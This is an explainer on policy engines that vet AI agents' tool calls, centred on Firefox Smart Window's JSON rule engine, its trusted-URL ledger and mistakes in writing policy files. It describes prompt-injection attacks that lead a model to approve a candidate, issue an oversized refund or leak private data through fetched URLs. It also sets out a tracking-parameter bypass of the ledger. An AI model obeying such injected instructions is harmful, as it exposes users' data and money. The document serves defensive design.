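# Checking AI agents' tool calls against JSON security policies: deny-first rules, safe conditions and decision logs

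## What a policy engine does between an AI agent and its tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a web page, search a database, send an email or issue a refund. A policy engine is ordinary code that checks each call against written rules before the call runs and decides whether to allow it. Most of the vocabulary comes from access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. Unlike the usual requester in access control, a language model produces output that is hard to predict, and it may be reading an attacker's text while it works.

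Such engines were in ordinary products by 2026. Mozilla has one in Smart Window, the AI assistant in its Firefox browser. The engine's rules are written in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), and anyone can read its source code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one as part of a cloud service for running agents, and Microsoft has published a draft specification for another.

### How a model's output becomes an action

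A language model only produces output; other software has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop that starts when the host program, the application connected to the model, sends the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. If the model outputs a tool call, the host reads the name and arguments, runs the matching function and sends back the result. The model may then output another tool call, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same loop.

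A call to an online shop's refund tool might look like this, in the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* (the tool is invented, the fields are real):

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 10000 }
}
```

The `id` lets the host match the result to the request, `name` selects the function, and `input` holds the arguments. No money has moved yet, because the call is still only data in the host's memory. The host can inspect, change or discard it, and a policy engine checks it before the function runs.

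### Why a rule in the prompt is not enough

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by marking which part of a query is data, so the database never treats it as a command. A model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), with no such marking, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks the problem may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside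 the model that limit what the system can do.

Google searched a large archive of public web pages and found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*. The best-known attacks at that point, however, were still researchers' demonstrations.

Developers often write their rules into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a case that Google built to show the weakness of this approach. A customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. If the only protection is a sentence in the prompt forbidding refunds above the order's value, both that sentence and the customer's message influence the model's decision. A clever enough message can override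 the rule, and a model update can also break it by changing how the model interprets the prompt. A check in code compares the requested refund with the order's value, so the wording of the customer's message can't affect the result.

The code check covers only what its author thought of. For example, a rule that checks each call separately would allow 68 refunds of $149, even though they total more than $10,000.

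Even so, security practitioners have largely settled on putting the firm limits in code. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports on 2026 guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, for companies that already have agents running or in development. They call default-deny at the tool invocation layer, where a call fails unless some rule permits it, the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. Their other defenses take time to become useful, since they want at least 30 days of baseline data before anyone tunes the rules that detect odd behavior. A default-deny check works from the first day and keeps working after an attacker has taken over the model's reasoning. This argument rests on how the check is designed; the article gives no measurements to support it, and AWS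 sells the kind of product the guidance recommends. Not everyone uses default-deny. Under the policy in Mozilla's *Security Policy Authorship Guide*, a call goes through if no rule denies it.

### Deciding and enforcing

The policy engine takes a proposed call and a set of rules and returns a decision. A separate part of the program, the enforcement point, receives the decision and stops the call if it was denied. This distinction is older than AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes it from SP 800-207, a publication of the US standards institute NIST, which places the enforcement point between a user and a resource. For an agent, the book moves the enforcement point to the action. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer's file but not to email it to someone.

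*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) gives the sequence as a short algorithm. The enforcement point intercepts the call and passes it to the engine with the rules and some stored state, such as past calls and remaining budgets. The engine returns a decision, which the system logs. If the engine denies the call, the caller gets an error and the tool doesn't run. If the decision requires approval, the system asks for it and returns an error if it is refused. The tool runs only after the call passes these checks.

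The engine's inputs are the action and its context. The action is the tool the agent is trying to call and the arguments it passes. The context is the information the surrounding system has about the request, such as who is logged in, which pages the user has opened, or how much this customer has already received in refunds. A rule can use that refund total to catch the sixty-eight small refunds.

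Separating the policy engine from the enforcement point lets a developer test the engine with invented calls, without a model or live tools. These tests don't cover the enforcement point, and even a flawless engine protects nothing if the host ignores its decisions. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) calls the engine itself the single enforcement point, although in its design separate interceptors, attached to each agent framework, catch the calls.

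Most engines choose among three outcomes: allow, deny, or ask a person. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents inside other programs, calls the third "prompt"; others call it "review" or "require approval". Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it opens sensitive sites on a fixed list and tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. Firefox's rules have only allow and deny. Some designs can also alter a call's arguments and let the changed call run.

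Asking a person to approve a call spares the rule's author a hard decision, but it passes that decision to a reviewer. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that people who must approve every action start approving by reflex, and are then blamed even though they never had a fair chance to review. It recommends keeping human approval for operations with serious consequences. Rittenhouse and Johnson agree, and would send high-impact actions to a person however confident the system is. An engine may also have nobody to ask. In Microsoft's draft, the default interceptor denies every call when the policy requires human approval.

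A denial usually goes back to the model as an error message, so the model can try something else. This helps when the first attempt was a mistake, but it also lets a manipulated agent probe the rules. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed calls are an early warning for anyone who reads the logs.

### What the arrangement depends on

*LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against policies written in the proof language Lean, and comes with a theorem that every call it allows satisfies the policy. An agent therefore cannot cause a change the policy denies, provided that every consequential call goes through LEANGUARD and that LEANGUARD has accurate information about the world. No engine can ensure these two conditions by itself, because they depend on how engineers build the system around it.

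The most obvious failure is a tool call that bypasses the check. When a developer switches on Anthropic's web search, web fetch or code execution, Anthropic's servers usually run the tool before the response reaches the host, so the host sees only a record of what happened. A host that wants to vet each web fetch has to provide its own fetching tool. A Google check that uses a language model as the judge has a similar gap because it does not evaluate streamed responses, according to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026). One remedy is to keep credentials away from the agent. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the monitor can add the credential to a web request after approving it, so an agent that never holds the credential gains little by contacting the service directly.

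The tool must run with the same arguments that the engine checked. If the host parses the JSON once for the check and again for execution, or if another component edits the call in between, the engine may approve a refund of $149 while the tool pays out $10,000. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) avoids this by forwarding only the argument object on which it enforced the policy. Engines that rewrite arguments need more care. In the algorithm from *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, the engine evaluates the original call, and the system then transforms the call and executes the result without a second evaluation, which is safe only if the transformations are trustworthy.

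Finally, the agent must not be able to change the engine, the rules or the facts the engine relies on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that grants bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The quantity can safely come from the model's tool call because it is part of the request being checked. The customer's tier comes from the login token, which the model cannot edit. If the tier were also an argument in the call, an attacker would only need to persuade the model to write "Platinum". Similarly, in the refund rule, the amount may come from the model, but the order's value has to come from the shop's database. OpenAI also advises developers that if the program already knows which order the customer means, it should pass the order number in code instead of making it an argument for the model to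 fill in.

Annotations that describe a tool's behavior deserve similar suspicion. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A rule that allows any tool labeled "read-only" relies on whoever wrote the label to have described the tool accurately.

### Where to put the check

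An engine can run inside the agent's own process. Microsoft's draft does this with adapters for popular agent frameworks, and Agentao builds the check into the runtime that executes the tools. The engine can then use any information available to the agent program, including session details and running totals, and it can check local actions, such as shell commands and file edits, that never touch a network. But if the agent writes code and runs it in the same process, that code may be able to reach the engine or its rules. A check inside the agent's process therefore needs a barrier like the sandbox Google uses for its support agent, which writes Python to calculate refunds. Code in that sandbox has no network access and a five-second limit.

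Browsers place the check in the host application. Firefox evaluates its rules when it dispatches a tool, and Chrome's confirmations also come from the browser. A browser has access to the list of pages the user has opened and can show the user a prompt. It also controls access to sensitive data. Chrome's model has no direct access to stored passwords, so signing in has to go through the browser and its confirmation step. The limitation of this approach is that a browser's rules cover only that browser, as Firefox's do.

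Companies with many agents tend to want a network gateway, a server that relays all traffic between agents and remote tools. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the clearest example. AWS made its policy feature generally available on March 3, 2026, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that security teams can set the rules without changing the agents' code. Once an administrator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. It also removes tools that the rules would always deny from the list it shows the agent. The rules are written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, in which a prohibition always overrides a permission. Since June 2026, the rules can also use Bedrock Guardrails, as Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports. Guardrails inspects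 text with small AI models, so the gateway's checks are no longer limited to fixed rules.

AWS argues that checks scattered through agents and tools become hard to audit, whereas a gateway provides a single checkpoint that the model cannot bypass. That checkpoint covers only traffic that goes through the gateway, so an agent can delete a file on its own disk without being checked. A gateway also has less information about the user than a browser does, and it has to parse the messages it relays. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) helps by repeating the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message body. A gateway that decides from the header alone still needs some assurance that the body names the same tool.

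For a single application with access to a user's private data, the host is probably the best place to run the policy engine, because the relevant context is already there. A company running dozens of agents from different teams has more reason to use a gateway. It can also use both, so that the gateway enforces company-wide limits and each host adds rules that depend on what its user is doing.

### Why the rules are data

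For one tool with one rule, an `if` statement in the tool's own code may be the sensible choice. With more rules, it gets hard to answer questions such as which tools can send data outside the company. Mozilla puts its rules in JSON files so that engineers can add or change a rule without writing a new JavaScript module. The rules are together in a few files, version control records who changed what, and a tester can run new rules against old calls without changing the program.

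Software can also analyze rules in a restricted format. AWS describes a discount rule that excludes limited-edition products, which is edited to exclude them only when the order is also larger than 200 items. The edit loosens the rule, even though an added condition can look like a tightening. For example, the new version grants a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused. Cedar's analyzer reports the new version as more permissive. This analysis is possible because Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which make programs in a language like Python hard to reason about. Rules written in JSON need an analyzer built for their particular format.

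Storing rules in data files limits their flexibility, since a rule can use only the tests that the engine already knows. In Firefox, adding a new kind of condition requires new code in the condition evaluator, the component that works out whether a condition holds. The files are also a target for attack, because anyone who can edit them can switch off the protection. Mozilla ships them inside the browser, reviews each change as it would a code change, and does not load rules from the network or from places that users can modify.

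## Following one tool call through the Firefox engine

In August 2026, Firefox's policy engine consisted of six JavaScript files, about 55 kilobytes in total according to Mozilla's source listing, and a folder of rules. The spring 2026 version had one rule, `block-unseen-links`. It applies to `get_page_content`, the tool that fetches the text of web pages for Smart Window's model. The rule denies any call for an address that the user has not made available, for example by opening the page in the current tab.

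According to Mozilla's authorship guide, the engine checks a tool call at dispatch, the step where Smart Window runs the function named in the call. But in the spring 2026 source, the dispatch code runs the tools without calling the engine, and `get_page_content` has a simpler check of its own. The integration tests do call the engine, with the real rule and invented tool calls, so a reader can still follow a request from start to finish.

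### From request to decision

To get a decision, a program calls the engine's `evaluate()` function with a session ID, which in the browser identifies the conversation, and an envelope with three parts:

```json
{
  "phase": "tool.execution",
  "action": {
    "tool": "get_page_content",
    "type": "tool.call",
    "tabId": "tab-1",
    "urls": ["https://example.com", "https://mozilla.org"]
  },
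  "context": {
    "requestId": "req-1",
    "currentTabId": "tab-1",
    "mentionedTabIds": ["tab-2"]
  }
}
```

The `phase` is the checkpoint the request has reached, and `tool.execution` means a tool is about to run. The `action` describes the tool call. The `context` contains the tab the user is in, any other tabs added to the message with an @mention, and an ID for the request.

The host program writes this envelope. The model puts the addresses in an argument named `url_list`, but the rule reads them from `action.urls`, so the host has to move them. If a programmer forgot this step, the engine would approve every address, because the condition treats a missing list like an empty one.

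The envelope goes to a component that Mozilla calls the orchestrator, which first looks up the rules for the phase. Every tab has a ledger of trusted web addresses. To determine which addresses this request may use, the orchestrator merges the current tab's ledger with those of the mentioned tabs and adds the result to the context as `linkLedger`.

The policy evaluator then goes through the rules in file order, skipping any whose match criteria don't fit the action. For each rule that fits, it passes the conditions one at a time to the condition evaluator and stops testing that rule's conditions when one fails. The first rule that denies the call ends the check. If no rule denies the call, the evaluator allows it. The orchestrator logs the decision and returns it to the caller.

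### The rule and its fields

Here is Mozilla's rule without its two free-text descriptions and with `effect` moved up (the order of fields makes no difference in JSON):

```json
{
  "id": "block-unseen-links",
  "phase": "tool.execution",
  "enabled": true,
  "match": {
    "action.type": "tool.call",
    "action.tool": "get_page_content"
  },
  "effect": "deny",
  "conditions": [
    {
      "type": "allUrlsIn",
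      "urls": "action.urls",
      "ledger": "context.linkLedger"
    }
  ],
  "onDeny": {
    "code": "UNSEEN_LINK",
    "reason": "URL not in selected request context"
  }
}
```

The `id` appears in decisions and logs. The `phase` must equal the phase in the envelope, or the orchestrator will not find the rule. The evaluator skips the rule if `enabled` is missing or false.

Under `match`, each key is a path into the action and each value is what the rule expects to find there. All the criteria have to fit. Mozilla's evaluator accepts three kinds of value:

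- An exact value, such as `get_page_content`, fits only itself.
- Alternatives with a pipe between them, such as `get_page_content|run_search`, fit either tool. The evaluator does not trim spaces, so `get_page_content | run_search` fits neither.
- An asterisk fits any value that is present. It works only on its own or as one of the alternatives, so `get_*` does not cover all tools whose names begin with "get".

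Match criteria can't use the context. The guide lists `context.sessionId` as an example path, but the evaluator passes an empty context to the function that resolves these paths. A rule that required a particular session ID in its match criteria would load without an error but never apply. Conditions receive the full context, so any test on the session has to go in a condition.

The `conditions` list here has one entry, of type `allUrlsIn`. Its `urls` and `ledger` fields are also paths, to the addresses in the call and to the merged ledger. The condition holds if every address is in the ledger. Mozilla's condition evaluator has three other types, which test a value for equality, test it against a text pattern, and check that a pattern does not occur in the call's parameters.

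In Firefox, a rule with the `effect` "deny" is a requirement rule. Its conditions describe an acceptable call, and it denies the call if any condition fails. Cedar and Microsoft's draft specification use trigger rules, which deny when the condition holds. Someone used to trigger rules might misread the field and try to block a tool's "full" mode with an `equals` condition for the value "full". In Firefox, that rule would let full-mode calls through and deny all the others.

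When the rule denies a call, the decision includes the two texts in `onDeny`, a code for programs and a reason for people. Firefox's rules with the effect "allow" also deny the call if a condition fails, but the decision then contains a generic code instead of one chosen by the rule's author.

### Four calls

Suppose the user is in tab 1, whose ledger contains `https://example.com`, and has mentioned tab 2, whose ledger contains `https://mozilla.org`. Mozilla's tests use these addresses, along with `https://evil.com` for a page that isn't in any ledger.

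The engine allows a call to `get_page_content` for both `example.com` and `mozilla.org`. The action fits the rule's match criteria, and the condition evaluator finds both addresses in the merged ledger, which has two entries. The condition holds, so the rule produces no decision. There are no other rules, so the evaluator allows the call. If the user had not mentioned tab 2, the orchestrator would have left that tab's ledger out of the merge, and the engine would have denied the call even though the page was open in another tab.

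In the log, this approved call looks just like one that no rule covers. The evaluator counts only rules that return a decision, and a deny rule returns none when all its conditions hold, so the evaluator attaches the note "Evaluated 0 policies, none denied" to a call it has just checked. In the bug report *Phase 2 POC*, Mozilla developer rconcepcion posted console output from an early test with the same problem, in which the evaluator approved a trusted address and then logged a warning that no policies had applied.

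If the model's call lists `example.com` and `evil.com`, the engine denies it. The match criteria still fit, but the condition evaluator does not find `evil.com`, so the condition fails. The decision has the effect "deny" and contains the rule's `id`, along with the code `UNSEEN_LINK` and the reason from the rule's `onDeny` field.

The denial covers the entire call, so if the host enforces it, the tool doesn't read `example.com` either. Mozilla's tests require this all-or-nothing behavior. The decision doesn't include the address that caused the denial. That address appears only in a console warning. If the host passes only the decision back to the model, the model can't identify which address to drop before retrying.

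No rule names Smart Window's `run_search` tool, which sends a query to the browser's default search engine. For a call with the query "flights to Lisbon", the orchestrator finds the rule for `tool.execution` and merges the ledgers as usual. The action's type matches, but the rule applies only to `get_page_content`, so the evaluator skips it and allows the call. It would also allow a query that contained the user's address, because no part of the engine has looked at the query.

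A wrong tool name in a rule has the same result. Mozilla's guide has a sample rule meant to keep email addresses out of searches of the user's history. The rule matches a tool named `search_history`, but Mozilla's tool definitions name it `search_browsing_history`. The guide presents the sample only as an illustration, but an engineer who copied it into the rules file would get a valid rule that never applied.

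The last case is a phase with no rules. The guide names three phases, `tool.execution`, `inference.request` and `inference.response`, but only `tool.execution` has a rule. If the host sends the call for `example.com` and `evil.com` again with the phase `inference.request`, the orchestrator finds no rules and allows the call without merging the ledgers or examining the action. It gives the reason "No policies for phase". An attacker who controls the model's output cannot exploit this directly, because the host's code sets the phase. But a programmer who misspells the phase switches off the check without seeing an error.

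### How an address gets into the ledger

The browser keeps the ledger, and the model has no tool for adding to it. In Mozilla's code, each tab has its own ledger, which holds up to 1,000 addresses, and each address expires after 30 minutes. Addresses from @mentions are stored with the conversation rather than with a tab. They don't expire, because a mention counts as explicit consent, and the engine includes them in every merge. All these addresses are held only in memory, so they are lost when the browser restarts.

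When the user submits a message that mentions a tab, Mozilla's chat code passes that tab's address to the conversation's ledger. According to the orchestrator's documentation, the tab ledgers get their addresses from page metadata. A page can declare a "canonical" address for itself in that metadata, so a hostile page could declare someone else's address or one that its author wants the model to fetch. The comments at the top of the ledger file mention a defense, which is to accept a declared address only if it belongs to the same site as the page. No function in the spring 2026 file does this, so the code that fills the ledger would have to.

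Before storing or looking up an address, the ledger code converts it to a standard form. It accepts only `http` and `https` addresses, changes the host name to lower case and sorts the query parameters (the name-and-value pairs after the question mark). It removes the fragment, which is the part after a `#` that points to a place on the page, and common tracking parameters, such as those that begin with `utm_`. If a user has opened `https://example.com/page`, the assistant's request to read `https://example.com/page#section` is therefore not denied just because of the added fragment.

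### Why this limits data theft

Fetching a page sends its address to the server, along with anything appended to it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that tell the model to fetch an address such as `https://attacker.example/collect?data=` with private text from the conversation added to the end. If the tool fetches that address, the private text ends up in the attacker's server log. The model's answer may look normal, and the user may never notice the request.

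The ledger blocks this because its entries come from the user's tabs and mentions, while the address containing the private text is created only after the model has read the hidden instructions. Even if `https://attacker.example/collect` were in the ledger, the version with `?data=alice@example.com` would not be. The check doesn't depend on recognizing the injection or judging whether a site is trustworthy.

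However, removing tracking parameters leaves a gap. Suppose the user has opened `https://attacker.example/post`, which puts that URL in the ledger, and the page contains a hidden instruction for the model to fetch `https://attacker.example/post?utm_source=alice@example.com`. The ledger code strips the parameter before comparing URLs and finds a trusted one, so the engine allows the call. If the tool then fetches the original URL, it sends the email address to the attacker. Fetching the standard form, without the parameter, would prevent this. The ledger's lookup function already returns that form, but the `allUrlsIn` condition only checks whether the lookup found a match.

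An attacker could also try to get many addresses into the ledger. With 1,000 planted addresses, the model's choice of which one to fetch can convey a three-digit number, and repeated fetches could convey more. The risk is small if the browser puts only the open page's address in a tab's ledger, but much larger if it adds every link on the page.

OpenAI also checks exact addresses, but its list contains those that an independent web crawler has already seen in public. ChatGPT can fetch these automatically. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, the system prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI chose this over a list of reputable domains partly because a reputable site may redirect a request to an attacker's server.

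OpenAI's list lets an agent read public pages that the user has never opened, which a research assistant needs. Mozilla's approach limits the agent to what the user has selected, which suits questions about open tabs and requires no index of the web. Neither makes the pages safe, since even an open tab can contain false information or instructions that distort the model's answer.

### The check Smart Window used in spring 2026

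The check inside `get_page_content` handles the same threat differently, using two flags that Mozilla's code keeps for each conversation, one for private data and one for untrusted input. Once set, a flag stays set. Reading a page sets both, because the browser loads it with the user's login credentials and the text could come from anyone. A newly set flag takes effect only after the current tool call finishes.

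The tool may fetch any `http` or `https` address unless both flags are on. Once they are, it can still read open tabs and fetch known addresses from open tabs, @mentions and the results of searches in the user's browsing history, but it refuses everything else. The reasoning is that stealing data through an address requires both private data and text from an attacker to direct the model, so a conversation with only one of them can stay unrestricted.

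This check can handle a call for `example.com` and `evil.com` differently than the engine does. If `example.com` is open in a tab and the conversation has just begun, the tool fetches both pages. If the model has already read a page, the tool returns the text of `example.com` and a refusal for `evil.com`, because it checks each address separately. It also compares addresses without removing tracking parameters, so the `utm_source` trick fails once both flags are on.

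The flags are more convenient for users because they let the assistant open a new page at the start of a conversation, which `block-unseen-links` would deny however harmless the conversation was. But the protection depends on setting the flags correctly. For instance, the tool that lists open tabs sets only the private-data flag, because Mozilla cuts tab titles to 100 characters and considers that too short to hold much of an injection.

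The engine could enforce nearly the same policy if the host copied the two flags into the action and the rule listed both under `match` with the value `true`. The rule would then require trusted addresses only in conversations with both flags on. The flags could not go under `conditions`, because a requirement rule denies as soon as one condition fails, so it would already restrict a conversation with only one flag on.

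Elsewhere in the spring source, the chat code uses the ledger to validate links in the model's answers. It merges the ledgers of all tabs, a wider set than the one for tool calls, and sends all of the conversation's trusted addresses to the process that displays the chat. That process checks the links against them.

### From the prototype to December 2026

The engine began in November 2025 as a prototype connected to an early version of the Smart Window interface. When rconcepcion moved the engine into Firefox's main source, he or she left out the connections to the interface because Mozilla was still moving the interface. Firefox 148 included the engine as an isolated component that was not supposed to affect the rest of the browser. The plan was for decisions to depend on the ledger and on whether the context was "tainted". By spring 2026 the orchestrator recorded the taint value in its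 log, but the engine's only rule didn't use it.

Each Smart Window originally created its own orchestrator. Mozilla later had all windows share one, with a separate ledger for each session. It also added the conversation-wide addresses from @mentions, which are missing from the ledger's description in Mozilla's earlier source listing.

The tools developed separately. An early version of Mozilla's dispatch code ran every tool call without a security check. Mozilla then added the flags to `get_page_content`, and they were still there when it began to offer Smart Window to users in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150. The public description also fits the flags. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* says that Firefox labels conversations involving untrusted content or private data so that it can restrict some of the assistant's actions. The description doesn't mention a list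 of trusted addresses.

There is no sign of new condition types since spring 2026. A new type would almost certainly have changed the size of the condition evaluator's file, which was 7,045 bytes in both early 2026 and August. The policy evaluator's size did not change either. New rules are harder to exclude because the August listing doesn't include the rules folder's size.

By December 2026, Mozilla's source still included the file for the two flags. The file of tool definitions had grown to about 73 kilobytes and probably included new tools that the spring version of `block-unseen-links` would not cover. File sizes aren't enough to determine whether Smart Window now calls the engine before it runs a tool. A reviewer can check whether the rule protects a particular release by searching that release's dispatch code for a call to `evaluate()` and confirming that a denial stops the tool.

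## Writing and loading the policy file

Mozilla's engineers wrote `block-unseen-links` for code they knew well. Many other rules begin as a sentence from someone who has never seen the code, such as a shop manager's "the agent may refund up to 100 dollars". Before an engine can apply that sentence, someone has to decide exactly what it means, write it in the engine's format and load the file. A mistake at any step can produce a rule that looks right but never blocks a tool call.

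### From a sentence to a rule

It's unclear from the manager's sentence whether the 100-dollar limit applies to each call, each order or each customer. A limit per call wouldn't stop a series of small refunds, so we'll assume the manager means 100 dollars in total per order. The rule's author then has to find every tool that can return money, which may include a store credit tool as well as `issue_refund`. The author also has to look up the unit each tool uses, because if `amount` is in cents, a limit of 100 blocks every refund over a dollar.

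The rule needs the new refund's amount, which is in the tool call, and the total of earlier refunds on the order. That total is in the shop's records, so the host has to look it up and add it to the context before each check.

Firefox's format can't yet express this limit, because none of the four condition types in Mozilla's evaluator compares numbers. A text pattern could match amounts from 1 to 100, but it couldn't add the earlier refunds, so the engine would need a new condition type. Microsoft's draft has operators such as "greater than", but each condition compares one field with one fixed value, so the host would have to calculate the sum and supply it.

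The author also has to get the direction of the condition right. For a limit of 100, the condition is a total of at most 100 in a requirement rule and a total over 100 in a trigger rule. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had this problem in *NOMOS* when they used a language model to turn written policies into rules. In one domain, some of the model's early rules were backwards and blocked the permitted case. They fixed this by having the model state only when to block, using conditions from a fixed list, and having ordinary code work out the form of the rule. They also run the extraction five times and keep the rules that win a majority vote.

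### The fields a rule needs

Engines name their fields differently, but a usable rule needs roughly the following:

- A unique ID, so that someone reading a log can find the rule behind a decision. In layered systems the ID can matter even more. Under Microsoft's draft, the engine drops a rule in a subfolder's file if a parent folder's file has a rule of the same name and the newer one isn't marked as an override. Accidentally reusing a name can therefore delete a rule.
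- Match criteria, conditions and an effect, as in `block-unseen-links`. Without match criteria, the rule would also test a weather lookup, which has no refund amount and would fail. Besides "deny" and "allow", other formats have effects such as "ask" or "audit".
- A reason for the denial. "Refunds above 100 dollars need a member of staff" gives the model something useful to pass on to the customer. In NOMOS, each rule stores the policy sentence it came from, word for word, and a blocked call returns that sentence. An auditor can also compare it with the rule.
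- A version.

A policy file can have a format version, which identifies the fields a loader should expect, and a content version, which identifies the rules in force on a given day. Microsoft's draft has both, and requires implementations to be able to list, field by field, the differences between two versions of a policy. Mozilla's rules file has neither. It doesn't need a content version because it ships inside Firefox, so the browser's build identifies the rules. A shop that updates its limits separately from its software needs to record the content version so that people can later tell which limit applied on a given date.

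### Duplicate keys

JSON's syntax permits the same key twice in one object:

```json
{ "limit": 100, "limit": 10000 }
```

The internet standard for JSON, Bray's *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (2017), recommends unique keys but doesn't require them. When a key is repeated, many parsers keep only the last value and others report an error, according to the passage of the standard quoted in *duplicate names in json*. JavaScript keeps the last value, under a rule quoted in *JSON Lesson* (2013). *Bug #86866 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects* (Hatlen, 2017) reported that the MySQL database kept only the first.

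Duplicate keys matter when two programs read the same policy. If a policy sets a limit first to 100 dollars and then to 10,000, a review tool may keep the first value while the engine keeps the last. The reviewer then approves a limit of 100 dollars, but the engine enforces 10,000. Some duplicates are deliberate, because JSON has no comments. A researcher at the security company Bishop Fox has met developers who write a key twice, once with a description and once with the real value. A `description` field in every rule makes this unnecessary.

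A loader has to catch duplicate keys while it parses the file. Mozilla's loader uses the browser's built-in JSON parser, which discards the earlier value before the validator checks the rule. Python's standard parser can pass every key and value to the program before it builds the object, so the check takes a few lines of code. A JavaScript loader needs a different parser or a separate pass over the text. A loader that refuses duplicates still conforms to the JSON specification, because TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* allows a program to restrict the texts it accepts.

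### Misspelled fields

Microsoft's draft requires engines to ignore unknown fields silently, so that older engines can read files written for newer ones. The list of rules and the default decision are both optional, and the default decision is "allow" unless the file sets another. If someone types `rule` instead of `rules`, the policy is still valid but has no rules. If someone types `default` instead of `defaults` when setting the default to deny, the engine allows every call that no rule matches. Engines are supposed to deny calls when a policy fails to load, but policies with these typos load without error.

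Ignoring unknown fields is sensible for ordinary data but risky in a policy, where an unknown field may restrict a permission. For example, if a later version of the format lets an allow rule carry an expiry date, an older engine that ignores the date will keep granting the permission after that date. Including a format version in the file is safer, because an older engine can then reject a file that is too new for it.

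The loader should reject any field in a security policy that it doesn't recognize. Documentation can't replace this check, because it can be inconsistent about field names. For example, the policy engine in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lets a rule include an explanation for a denied call. Google's *Policy engine* documentation lists that field as `denyMessage` but writes it as `deny_message` in one of its samples.

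The same strictness should extend to values. A loader should check each operator or condition type against a list of valid ones and the fields each takes. It should also check value types, because JavaScript treats any non-empty string as true, so a rule with the string `"false"` in `"enabled": "false"` would be switched on. Mozilla's validator rejects this mistake. A small engine documented on pkg.go.dev, the Go package index, is more lenient and treats any unrecognized decision as "ask", so a typo in "deny" prompts the user instead of letting the call straight through.

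### Tool names that don't exist

A misspelled tool name is harder to catch, because the loader needs to know which tools exist. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks its rules against its own tools when it starts. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a tool appears on screen as "Stop Task" but is actually named `TaskStop`. A deny rule for "Stop Task" matches nothing, so Claude Code prints a warning.

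The check skips any name that contains an underscore or an asterisk. Tools from Model Context Protocol servers all have underscores in their names. If a shop's refund tool were named `mcp__shop__issue_refund`, a deny rule with the misspelled name `mcp__shop__isue_refund` would produce no warning. The exemption probably exists because such tools can appear after startup. A host could instead repeat the check whenever its list of tools changes.

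A rule that names a real tool can still have no effect. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Grep(docs/**)`, but it checks file searches only against `Read` rules, so denying `Grep` for that folder doesn't block searches there.

Yu and colleagues also compare each rule with the tools' argument lists. Of 79 candidate rules that their model extracted from an airline's policy, eight read an argument that the tool didn't have. The effect of such a mistake depends on the form of the rule. If a refund rule misspells `amount` as `ammount`, a requirement rule blocks every refund because the value it requires is missing. A trigger rule allows every refund, however large, because its condition is never met. Blocked refunds will soon bring complaints, but excessive ones may go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts.

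They also look for rules that block the tools needed to satisfy them. The model turned a retailer's instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked all tools until the user was authenticated, including the two that perform the authentication. Their code removes those two from the rule. These checks need only the rule, the tool schemas and two small tables, and most of them run again every time the file is loaded, so they also cover rules edited by hand. However, the checks examine one rule at a time, so they can miss a pair of rules that each block the tools needed to satisfy the other.

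### What Firefox's loader checks

If one rule in the file is invalid, Mozilla's loader throws an error and the engine doesn't start. But the loader mostly checks whether fields are present. The table shows how the spring 2026 code handles a refund rule in Firefox's format, assuming someone has added a condition type for sums of money.

| Mistake in the refund rule | Does the file load? | Result |
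|---|---|---|
| `effect` is "block" | No | The engine doesn't start |
| `onDeny` has no reason | No | The engine doesn't start |
| `enabled` is misspelled | Yes | The rule is off and refunds have no limit |
| `phase` is "tool.exection" | Yes | The engine never looks the rule up, so refunds have no limit |
| The tool name is misspelled | Yes | The rule never applies, so refunds have no limit |
| `conditions` is an empty list | Yes | The rule can't fail, so refunds have no limit |
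| The condition's `type` is misspelled | Yes | The rule denies every refund |
| `match` is empty | Yes | The rule applies to every tool and denies calls without an amount |

In Firefox, a rule with the effect "deny" denies a matching tool call only when one of the rule's conditions fails. A deny rule with an empty list of conditions therefore never denies a call, which is easy to miss when writing a rule to ban a tool completely.

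A misspelled `enabled` field is hard to diagnose because the evaluator skips a rule when the field is missing, while the orchestrator's status report lists that rule as enabled.

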